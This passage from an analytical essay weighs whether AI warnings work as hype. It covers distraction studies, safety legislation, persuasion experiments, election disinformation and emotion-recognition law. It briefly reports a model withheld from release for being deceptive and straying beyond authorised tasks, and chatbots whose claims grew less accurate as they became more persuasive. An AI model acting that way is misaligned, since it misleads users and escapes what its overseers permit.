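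The politics of 2026 also differ from what Vallor described. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that President Trump was resisting calls for more oversight from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. If these companies escaped federal rules, they did so largely because the president didn't share the alarm, which is nearly the opposite of Vallor's bargain. Their requests may have been self-interested, since a large company can often afford to comply with rules that would ruin a small rival. To show that alarm helped the companies avoid regulation, a critic would have to find officials who held back because they trusted the companies.

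### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

In June 2023 *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how the public debates risk, quotes the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, had just called the extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Baker said such talk distracts the public and regulators from stolen data, exploited labour and other present harms. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had organised the statement, replied that considering only present harms would be as reckless as ignoring them.

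Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

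Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. Not every study asked all three questions.

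If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about it should give those harms lower ratings. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. The P value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions in advance. With so many tests, a few will have low P values by chance, so they adjusted the values to allow for this.

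| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
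| Impact if they happened | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happened | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results suggests distraction. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It didn't recur in the larger Study 3, which the researchers designed partly to repeat the earlier studies. The only clear result, from Study 1, was in the opposite direction. Participants in every group of Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and that those harms were more likely. The article's title makes a slightly stronger claim than the text, where the researchers report only that there was no "consistent evidence" of distraction.

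*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the finding and suggested that people who start worrying about one danger from AI usually don't stop worrying about others. It also criticized Hoes for announcing the paper with a dismissive phrase about "sci-fi doom". If the phrase reveals a bias, it is against the people her result helps, which makes the result more believable. No other team seems to have repeated the experiments.

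The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. This is fairly direct evidence that frightening stories make AI seem more powerful, although the question mixed what AI could do with what it probably would do. People who think AI is more capable of destroying them may not be more eager to subscribe to it, and participants were not asked whether they were.

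The experiments also don't address much of the complaint about distraction. Participants could give every danger a ten, but a Senate committee has limited days for hearings and a foundation has limited money. Reading five headlines once is also a weak imitation of years of news. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts that the study is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

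Vallor's account of the closed ethics teams is the most concrete evidence of distraction inside institutions. It shows companies moving from present harms to future ones, but many of the cuts came before the extinction statement, so it can't have caused those. It may have given the companies a respectable reason not to rehire anyone. However, Vallor welcomed President Biden's executive order on AI as a step towards dealing with "the most urgent risks". Biden signed the order in October 2023, after seven months of headlines about extinction.

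### What alarm has cost

On 23 September 2026, fifteen days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Their bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti reports that the bill would also stop development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy such systems, and some violations could lead to 20 years in prison. Employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that people in industry and government were already calling for a pause.

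The warnings have led two prominent legislators to propose banning the product, which is some evidence against the view that they work as advertising. The bill has little chance in a Republican Congress, however, and has had almost no effect on the companies yet.

State laws have already imposed some small costs. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will allow only 72 hours for such reports and fine companies up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The New York law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois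 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The companies have fought harder against stricter rules. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety helped to draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Bareis reports that big technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Bareis dislikes the bill's emphasis on catastrophe and counts the bill among the effects of doomsday talk. If so, doomsday talk led to a bill that the companies tried to stop. This shows that alarm has consequences the companies can't control, but it doesn't refute the advertising theory, because a company may want customers to be frightened without wanting new laws.

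Some people in the industry now want less alarm. In April 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked AI leaders to tone down their language as they faced personal attacks (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better*). He would have had little reason to ask if he thought fear was good for business.

Amodei describes a different harm in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people worried about AI got the most attention, using language like that of religion or science fiction, and that this made a backlash inevitable. By 2025 and 2026, excitement about AI's opportunities was driving many political decisions. If he is right, exaggerated warnings may have helped the companies by discrediting the case for regulating them, rather than by advertising their products.

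What the alarm is about matters too. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public pressure, and that concern rises more when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental illness. A company that wanted to seem powerful without provoking voters might therefore prefer to talk about extinction. But Trippenbach and colleagues wrote this ten months before Coxon's posts, which spread much further than earlier warnings.

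OpenAI lost time when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* had learned that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people authorised. This makes poor advertising, even if a cynic could see it as another announcement that a model was too dangerous to release. A business choosing an AI system doesn't want one that deceives it and ignores its instructions. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would have affected OpenAI's own customers, whereas Mythos was mainly a danger to other people's computers. OpenAI's loss was also limited, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

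### Why a motive doesn't settle the truth

Suppose that alarm does help the companies. Their warnings could still be true, as Leigh Phillips argued against Richard Seymour, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a self-interested warning is worth. In this case the rule is:

P(danger, given a warning) = P(warning, given danger) × P(danger) ÷ P(warning)

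Suppose, in an invented example, that 100 of 1,000 new AI models are seriously dangerous and 900 are not. An outsider who has heard no warnings should give each model a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. Companies enjoy the publicity, so they warn about 80 percent of the harmless models. They warn about 90 percent of the dangerous ones, because some companies would have done so even without the publicity.

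The outsider then hears 720 warnings about harmless models and 90 about dangerous ones, so about 11 percent of the models with warnings are dangerous. In the formula, that is 0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 0.81. The warning raises her estimate by only about one percentage point, because the companies would probably have issued it whether or not the model was dangerous.

A sceptic who says "they would say that, wouldn't they?" is therefore right to ignore the warning but wrong to conclude that the model is harmless, because the chance of danger is still slightly higher than it was before the company spoke. The warning would count against the danger only if companies were less likely to warn about dangerous models than about harmless ones. This could happen if they feared lawsuits over real dangers and boasted only about imaginary ones. If they warned about only half of the dangerous models, a warning would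 lower the chance of danger to 50 in 770, or 6.5 percent. But the sceptic would need evidence that companies behave this way, beyond their motive for boasting.

Suppose an independent laboratory then tests all 810 models. It correctly flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless ones, or 81 dangerous models and 72 harmless ones. A model that fails the test therefore has a 53 percent chance of being dangerous. Nearly all of the rise from 10 percent comes from the laboratory's test. The British institute provided a similar independent test of Mythos, which gave even readers who disregarded everything Anthropic had said good reason to think the model was a better hacker than earlier ones.

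The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. A company that would call its product safe in any case has told nobody anything by doing so.

### What would show that alarm helps

Researchers could test the advertising theory with an experiment on investors or corporate buyers. They could give all participants the same description of an AI product and the same test results, add a warning about catastrophe for half of them, and ask everyone what they would pay. If those who saw the warning offered more, the warning would be advertising the product beyond what its abilities justified. Hoes and Gilardi partly addressed this in Study 2 by asking participants how powerful they thought AI was, but their article concentrates on distraction and gives no result for that question.

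Sales and investment records would also help test the theory, especially around warnings whose timing the companies didn't choose. When a company publishes its own warning on the day it launches a product, nobody can separate the effects of the two. Coxon, however, chose the date of his resignation. If Anthropic's orders or its share price among private investors rose in the following days relative to similar companies, that would support the theory, and a fall would count against it. Internal documents would be even better evidence if they showed that a marketing department had tested several descriptions of a model and chosen the frightening one because customers liked it.

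To test whether institutions are distracted, researchers would have to count scarce resources, such as days of hearings, research grants and reporters' time. They should count the total for each topic as well as its share. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 articles about biased algorithms and none about extinction one year, then 120 about bias and 300 about extinction the next. Bias has fallen from all of the newspaper's coverage of AI risk to 29 percent, even though it published 20 more articles on the subject.

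## AI-ethics critics on manipulation and disinformation

AI-ethics critics sometimes exaggerate AI's powers too. A common claim is that generative AI can change people's opinions at will, or will produce so many convincing lies that elections stop working. Researchers have now run experiments on more than 100,000 people to test how persuasive chatbots are.

### What the critics claimed

The signatories of the pause letter feared that machines would "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", and many people who weren't worried about losing control of AI expected the same. In 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey of about 1,500 experts and policy makers, who ranked false information as the top global risk for the next two years. According to a post on the forum's website, much of this concern came from AI's potential to "flood global information systems with false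 narratives".

The 2024 US presidential election was supposed to be the "first AI election". According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), experts warned that voters would face a flood of deepfakes (realistic fake pictures, video or sound) and fabricated evidence of fraud. The article's headline repeats the warning for the 2026 midterms.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) warn that malicious actors who gained control of AI systems could exploit people's reliance on those systems to "execute mass persuasion campaigns", and in extreme cases could influence who wins an election. Unlike most people who give such warnings, they had run their own experiments.

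AI companies have made similar claims about a flood of disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote on AI Snake Oil that OpenAI cited disinformation as a reason for revealing so little about GPT-4, as it had when it held back GPT-2. They added that this fear gives companies "the perfect justification" for keeping their models closed. Newton (2026) reported in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* that the leading companies set up election "war rooms" before the 2026 midterms.

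The match is weaker on persuasion. OpenAI did rate political persuasion a "medium risk" of o1, a model it released in 2024. But Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, object that the company mainly asked people how persuasive the model's messages seemed, which rarely predicts whether a message changes anyone's mind. A critic who cited the rating as proof of AI's power would be repeating an untested claim, which is what Vinsel complains about. Still, a company that sells chatbots to the public, unlike one that sells advertising, has little reason to boast that its product can override people's convictions.

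Many critics claim much less. Bayar (2026) warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that a campaign's chatbot may give voters false information or make promises the campaign doesn't endorse. A chatbot can do either without persuading anyone. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts fear voters will start to doubt things that are real. Narayanan and Kapoor were more worried about careless use. For example, the news site CNET used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41. None of these critics credits AI with power over people's minds, so the charge of criti-hype doesn't apply to them.

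### The distribution argument

Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the pause letter by arguing that disinformation is easy to write but hard to spread, because reaching a large audience takes followers, money or the help of someone the audience trusts. They also pointed out that models capable of writing disinformation had been free to download for some time, and that no prominent disinformation campaign had used them.

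As an example, Kapoor told Semafor in September 2023 about a fake picture of a bombing at the Pentagon that had spread on Twitter that year. It was "a really shoddy job" in which the fences blended into each other, but it spread because a verified account had posted it. A better image generator would have made little difference, and Kapoor thought that social media companies could do more about such hoaxes than AI developers could. He was more concerned about sexual and other deepfakes made without a person's consent, because they can ruin someone's life without going viral.

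Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) made the best-known sceptical case in *Misinformation reloaded?*. They called fears that AI would increase the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation "overblown". The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the paper, *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, gives some of the reasons. Higher quality can conflict with a propagandist's other aims, such as looking authentic, since a shaky phone video may convince people better than a polished one. AI also does little to improve the systems that target messages at chosen groups, and most recipients ignore such messages anyway. Simon, Altay and Mercier also said it was so far unproven that AI would write more persuasive messages.

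The sceptics made separate arguments about reach and persuasion, and the one about reach has held up better. It depends on how people find and share information, which a better language model doesn't automatically change. The argument about persuasion relied on a lack of evidence, since in 2023 hardly anyone had tested whether a chatbot could talk people out of a political opinion.

### The elections of 2024 and 2026

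In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) looked back at the 2024 elections and concluded that AI hadn't had the outsized effects predicted, and that traditional sources of influence had mattered more.

This wasn't because AI material was rare. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, cite a study of posts on X about the US presidential election, in which roughly 12 percent of the images were AI-generated. But much political AI content isn't meant to deceive. People share obvious fakes to flatter a politician they like or mock one they don't, so AI images can be widespread without many people believing them.

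Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that the $187 million was over 3,000 times the 2024 figure, and that 90 percent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. The increase mostly reflects how little campaigns spent in 2024, which these figures imply was about $62,000 at most.

The Republicans then lost badly. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that the Democrat James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won the Senate race in Texas. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that whoever has the most deepfakes can decide an election. But the result doesn't show what effect the ads had, because the Republicans might have lost by more without them, or the ads might have cost them votes. To find out,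 a campaign would have to show the ads in some randomly chosen districts and not in others.

Gueorguieva and her colleagues studied a more ordinary use of AI by running detection software on websites, emails and X posts from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025. Detectable AI content rose significantly, challengers produced more of it than incumbents, and campaigns often didn't disclose it. The software makes mistakes, and the study doesn't show how the material affected voters.

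An incident from October 2026 complicates the distribution argument. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 false news stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published the stories because they seemed authentic, so better writing helped with distribution by getting the stories past editors. OpenAI detected and stopped the operation, and Ahmed gives no evidence that the stories changed anybody's vote.

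The other incident began on 20 October, the day after early voting opened in Texas. A Russia-linked video, probably made with AI, falsely accused Talarico of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, AI tools from Google and Microsoft then repeated the video's falsehoods to users. In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor could treat AI as a way to write lies that would still need social media to spread. By 2026 AI tools were also spreading lies, and users may have found them more trustworthy than a stranger's post.

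Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a Pew survey in which only 8 percent of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. They also report an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton, who found that chatbots answered practical questions about voting accurately about 92 to 95 percent of the time, though less often in Spanish. Errors at that rate are a serious fault in a source people use to find their polling place, but they are inaccuracies rather than a plot to control anyone.

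Critics sometimes treat tests of what AI can produce as evidence of how it would affect voters. In an Atlantic article excerpted in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026), Toluse Olorunnipa calls one set of safeguard tests "ominous" because several chatbots produced realistic photos of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox. The results are a good reason to improve the safeguards, but they don't show how many people would see such a picture or whether it would change their minds.

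### Experiments on persuasion

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 people for ten-minute written debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. Participants rated how much they agreed with the proposition before and after the debate.

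GPT-4 did best when it had the personal data. The odds that a participant moved towards its side were then 81.2 percent higher than in a debate between two people without such data, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 26 to 161 percent. This means that when GPT-4 and a human opponent weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time. Without the data, the odds were 21.9 percent higher, a difference that could have been due to chance. The human opponents were also weak persuaders, since people who debated another person tended to become more convinced of the side they had been told to argue.

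The result seemed to confirm the fear that AI could use personal data to manipulate people. But in September 2026 the researchers published an *Author Correction*. They had miscalculated the comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal data, and the correct P value was 0.07, not 0.04. The study therefore no longer shows that the data made GPT-4 more persuasive, though it may have been too small to detect an effect.

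Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with a control group.

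Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, and never more than one point with any method tested. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages from a language model were not clearly better than a generic one. Simon, Altay and Mercier were right on this point. The claim that AI can find each voter's secret weakness, probably the most frightening version of the manipulation claim, has little experimental support.

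Information made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the models only to be as persuasive as possible, they moved people by 8.3 points. When told to use plenty of facts and evidence, they moved people by 10.6 points. A chat was also 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

Bigger models were somewhat more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, but further training could have a larger effect. The researchers built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose replies for a small, freely available model. This made the small model at least as persuasive as a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, so safeguards at the big companies can't prevent others from building a persuasive chatbot.

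The chatbots became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Across the study, the researchers rated 81 percent of the models' factual claims as accurate. But when they told one version of GPT-4o to use information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. They estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. A campaign could therefore spread a lot of false information without telling its chatbot to lie, which makes Bayar's modest warning more convincing.

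Opinions about a policy are usually easier to change than support for a candidate. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change candidate support in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025). The chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot for about six minutes. The largest shift was almost 4 points on a 100-point scale, among people who supported the other candidate. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* says these were Trump's supporters, but Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* says they were Harris's.

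AEI puts the chatbots' effect at about four times that of an average political advertisement in 2016 or 2020, and the effects in Canada and Poland were larger. Yet according to Science News, the chatbots seldom changed how people planned to vote. Participants felt warmer towards the opposing candidate but still supported their own.

The comparison with advertising changed quickly as the models improved. In their 2025 study, Chen, Kalla and colleagues ran two experiments with 10,417 people and found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign videos. Chen, Kalla and Le then tested newer models on 19,145 people. A conversation with a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for cheaper tuition at state colleges by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. The chatbots also did better on the minimum wage, although the researchers took the figure for human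 persuasion from their earlier study. The videos lasted a minute at most, so part of the chatbots' lead may come from the extra time people spent with them.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI against much stronger human opponents. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person.

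Speed seems to explain most of this. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims, which persuaded them about as well as true ones.

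Earlier in 2026, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had tested whether talking to an AI changes what people do, in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They asked 14,779 British adults to talk to an AI about a real petition or about something unrelated to politics. Talking about the petition made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it in one experiment and 19.7 points in another. Like Facebook's reminders to vote, the AI mainly prompted action from people who were already sympathetic to the cause. The instructions that made the AI best at changing minds did not produce the most signatures.

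### From a paid conversation to a vote

Nearly all these experiments paid people to take part, whereas a campaign first has to get voters' attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues use an old distinction from political science between receiving a message and accepting it. The experiments measure acceptance among people who have already received the message, so they leave out reception, which Narayanan and Kapoor considered the hard part.

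A chatbot's effect on an election depends heavily on how many people talk to it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a state has a million voters, and a ten-minute conversation with a campaign's chatbot makes one opponent in 20 switch sides. If 400,000 opponents had the conversation, 20,000 would switch. If the campaign could persuade only 2 percent of them to have it, 8,000 would talk to the chatbot and 400 would switch. That would change the margin between the candidates by 800 votes, or 0.08 percent of the electorate, which would decide only a very close race, and a rival campaign's chatbot could offset it.

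Lower costs give campaigns some reason to try chatbots. Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people into the conversation, compared with $100 by traditional methods. They added that traditional methods were much easier to expand. A campaign can readily buy more television time, but getting a million people to argue with a chatbot is harder.

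The effect also has to last until election day. In the *Science* study, a little over a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the study with elite debaters, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. A conversation in January will therefore do little for a candidate in November, but one in the last week of October might do much more.

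A paid survey is artificial in other ways. Participants in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, and nobody broke in to argue the other side. But people in the *Science* study could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid, and they continued for seven on average. They may have been more willing to talk politics with a machine than the sceptics would expect.

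CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported in October 2026 that some campaigns were trying AI text messages, mostly to hear from more voters but sometimes to persuade them. Companies that run popular chatbots already have an audience, because hundreds of millions of people talk to one every week. If such a company, or someone who had broken into its systems, quietly made the chatbot favour a candidate, reaching voters would be much less of a problem. Chen, Kalla and Le describe this danger. Their warning isn't criti-hype, because their experiments support what they say about persuasion and they present this manipulation as a possibility.

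### "Overblown" needs a date and a number

No experiment has found an AI that can change opinions at will. Even the AI debaters failed to persuade about half of the people who began as opponents. A critic who claims in 2026 that AI can manipulate people at will is going beyond the evidence. Her claim is criti-hype if she took it from OpenAI's risk rating or a campaign consultant's brochure, and a false alarm otherwise.

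The sceptics' word "overblown" has a similar weakness, because readers can't tell from it how large an effect would prove it wrong. Someone who read it in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that chatbots wouldn't out-argue champion debaters or beat campaign advertisements within three years. Chatbots have now done both, at least in experiments. The same reader could also have concluded, correctly, that AI wouldn't visibly decide the 2024 elections.

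Chen, Kalla and colleagues were more careful in May 2025. They wrote that chatbots "today likely do not pose a substantial persuasion threat to democratic societies", gave the cost per persuaded voter, and said the risk would probably grow as more people used chatbots. Their finding that chatbots only matched advertisements was out of date within a year, but readers could tell which part had changed and what to watch next, such as the share of voters who ask a chatbot about an election, which Pew put at 8 percent for the midterms.

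## AI-ethics critics on surveillance and job replacement

Critics can do more damage by overrating a surveillance system than by overrating a chatbot's powers of persuasion, which mostly misleads their readers. Governments buy surveillance systems and write rules for them. If they base those rules on the vendor's claims, they may ban something the product can't do while still allowing the harm it already causes.

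### A warning that lost its "if"

Senator Jeff Merkley doesn't seem to have expressed the fear that Sharma attributes to him, that emotion recognition software will expose dissidents. Sharma's example of a misdirected law, a ban on the software only at protests, starts from that fear. The paper cites *Facial recognition deployments with lax regulation under scrutiny worldwide* (2021), a news article that Merkley's office copied to his website from the trade publication Biometric Update. In the article, Merkley talks about drones, face recognition cameras, phone scans and heavy policing. The warning about emotion recognition comes later, from an essay on the human rights site OpenGlobalRights.

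That essay, *How emotion recognition software strengthens dictatorships and threatens democracies*, describes a hypothetical rally in Pyongyang where soldiers' cameras tell them "with certainty" who is only pretending to cheer, and calls this scenario "not improbable". Several paragraphs later, it says the software would give dictators control of body and mind "if it worked", describes the software as highly flawed, and supports a complete ban.

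Retellings soon dropped the "if". Biometric Update's summary said that governments might find it "extremely easy" to spot dissidents, even in large crowds. Sharma's paper says the software spots them "hyper-accurately" and attributes the worry to a US senator. Each retelling made the software sound more impressive, although nobody involved was selling it. Sharma was warning against criti-hype at the time, which suggests that even a careful writer can easily add to it. The essay's writer also made the mistake more likely by putting the frightening scene first and the doubts later.

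Merkley's recorded worry about protesters is about face recognition. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg about Meta's plans for smart glasses, published by Capitol Releases, he and two other senators wrote that federal agencies already use it "to identify individuals engaged in lawful protest activity". His office's announcement, *Merkley, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Ban Government Use of Facial Recognition*, describes a bill that goes well beyond protests and would end government use of biometric technology, which identifies or assesses people from their bodies. The bill would not cover private employers, so job applicants would still need separate protection.

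Sharma's reasoning is sound even without Merkley, because a legislator who believes the software works may see no harm in using it at a job interview. Accepting the vendor's claim also means giving up a legal argument, since a critic who tells the US Federal Trade Commission that the software reads minds can't also complain of false advertising. The commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has warned them not to claim that an AI product can do more than current technology allows. But Sharma found no case, as of 2024, in which it had punished a company for this, and it has no authority over police departments.

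### Attacking the science in Europe

Campaigners in Europe told legislators that emotion recognition doesn't work. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, treated most uses of it as low-risk and required little more than telling people when a system was being used on them. In a 2023 article, Marda and Jakubowska, from the rights organisations ARTICLE 19 and EDRi, objected that this would legitimise a technology that lacks scientific support.

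Most commercial systems that infer emotions from faces rely on the psychologist Paul Ekman's theory that emotions show on the face in the same way in every culture, sometimes only for a moment. Marda and Jakubowska cite a 2019 review of more than a thousand papers that found no reliable link between facial expressions and inner feelings. They also describe an American programme, begun in 2007, that trained airport security officers to spot fear and deception. Some of the officers thought the programme lacked scientific validity, and the government's auditors recommended cutting its funding.

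Marda and Jakubowska conclude that these systems "will never do what they claim to do". That claim goes further than the review, which is strong evidence against reading emotions from faces alone but can't rule out future systems that also use a person's words and history. Sharma admits that many researchers think the difficulty can be overcome, and the Center for Data Innovation argues that most criticisms of the technology don't stand up to scrutiny. But legislators can stop employers using something that doesn't work now, even if it might work later. Marda and Jakubowska also argue that even a working system would require constant surveillance and intrude on people's inner lives.

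The campaigners won only part of the ban they wanted on emotion recognition. In *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, a set of proposed amendments, EDRi and its allies asked to ban all uses except some tools for people with disabilities. The European Parliament voted for a ban covering schools, workplaces, police and borders, according to EUbusiness, but the final law covers only workplaces and education. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the ban extends to hiring, systems with a medical or safety purpose are exempt, and shops may still use the technology on their customers.

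The law's official explanation, on the European Commission's *Recital 44* page, cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems, then bases the ban on the unequal power between employers and staff, or schools and students. A suspect in a police station has even less power, so by this reasoning the ban should cover police use too. Caso (2025), in *In the name of security (against science)*, objects that the ban is very narrow given the law's stated concerns about the science.

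Europe therefore ended up with a law that protects job applicants but leaves protesters exposed, roughly the reverse of the American law that Sharma feared. Attacks on the science got doubts about it into the law but didn't stop governments from keeping the technology for security. Uses outside the ban count as high-risk and face extra rules, but the EU has postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

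The ban on inferring emotions might not cover a product like QuitSense, the fictional program that claims to predict resignations. The Future of Privacy Forum discusses software that infers from an employee's face in meetings that she intends to resign, and finds the law unclear on whether the ban also covers intentions. The ban wouldn't apply to the points QuitSense assigns for lateness and long commutes in any case, because they don't use biometric data.

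### The fallacy of AI functionality

Sharma borrowed the idea of impossible AI from *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, in which Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three colleagues criticize the more general habit of discussing whether an AI system is fair, transparent or trustworthy without first checking that it works. Somebody has to weigh the benefits and costs of a product that works, but one that doesn't has no place on the market, which leaves much less to argue about.

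Their examples include MIDAS, software that Michigan used to detect unemployment benefit fraud. It wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases. One of the people wrongly accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. An ethicist could have asked whether MIDAS explained its decisions or treated racial groups equally, but the false accusation would have ruined him even if MIDAS had done both.

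According to Raji and her colleagues, auditors of hiring software concentrate on the "four-fifths rule", which a tool passes if it selects people from every group at a rate that is at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. Auditors rarely check whether the tool picks good workers. A program that tossed a coin for each applicant would select about half of every group and would probably pass.

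To classify the ways in which AI fails, the researchers started with a database of more than 800 incidents and kept 283, dated from 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. They sorted the causes into four groups:

- tasks that no system can do, such as detecting criminality from a face
- mistakes in design or construction
- failures that appear only after people start using the system
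- false or exaggerated descriptions of what it can do

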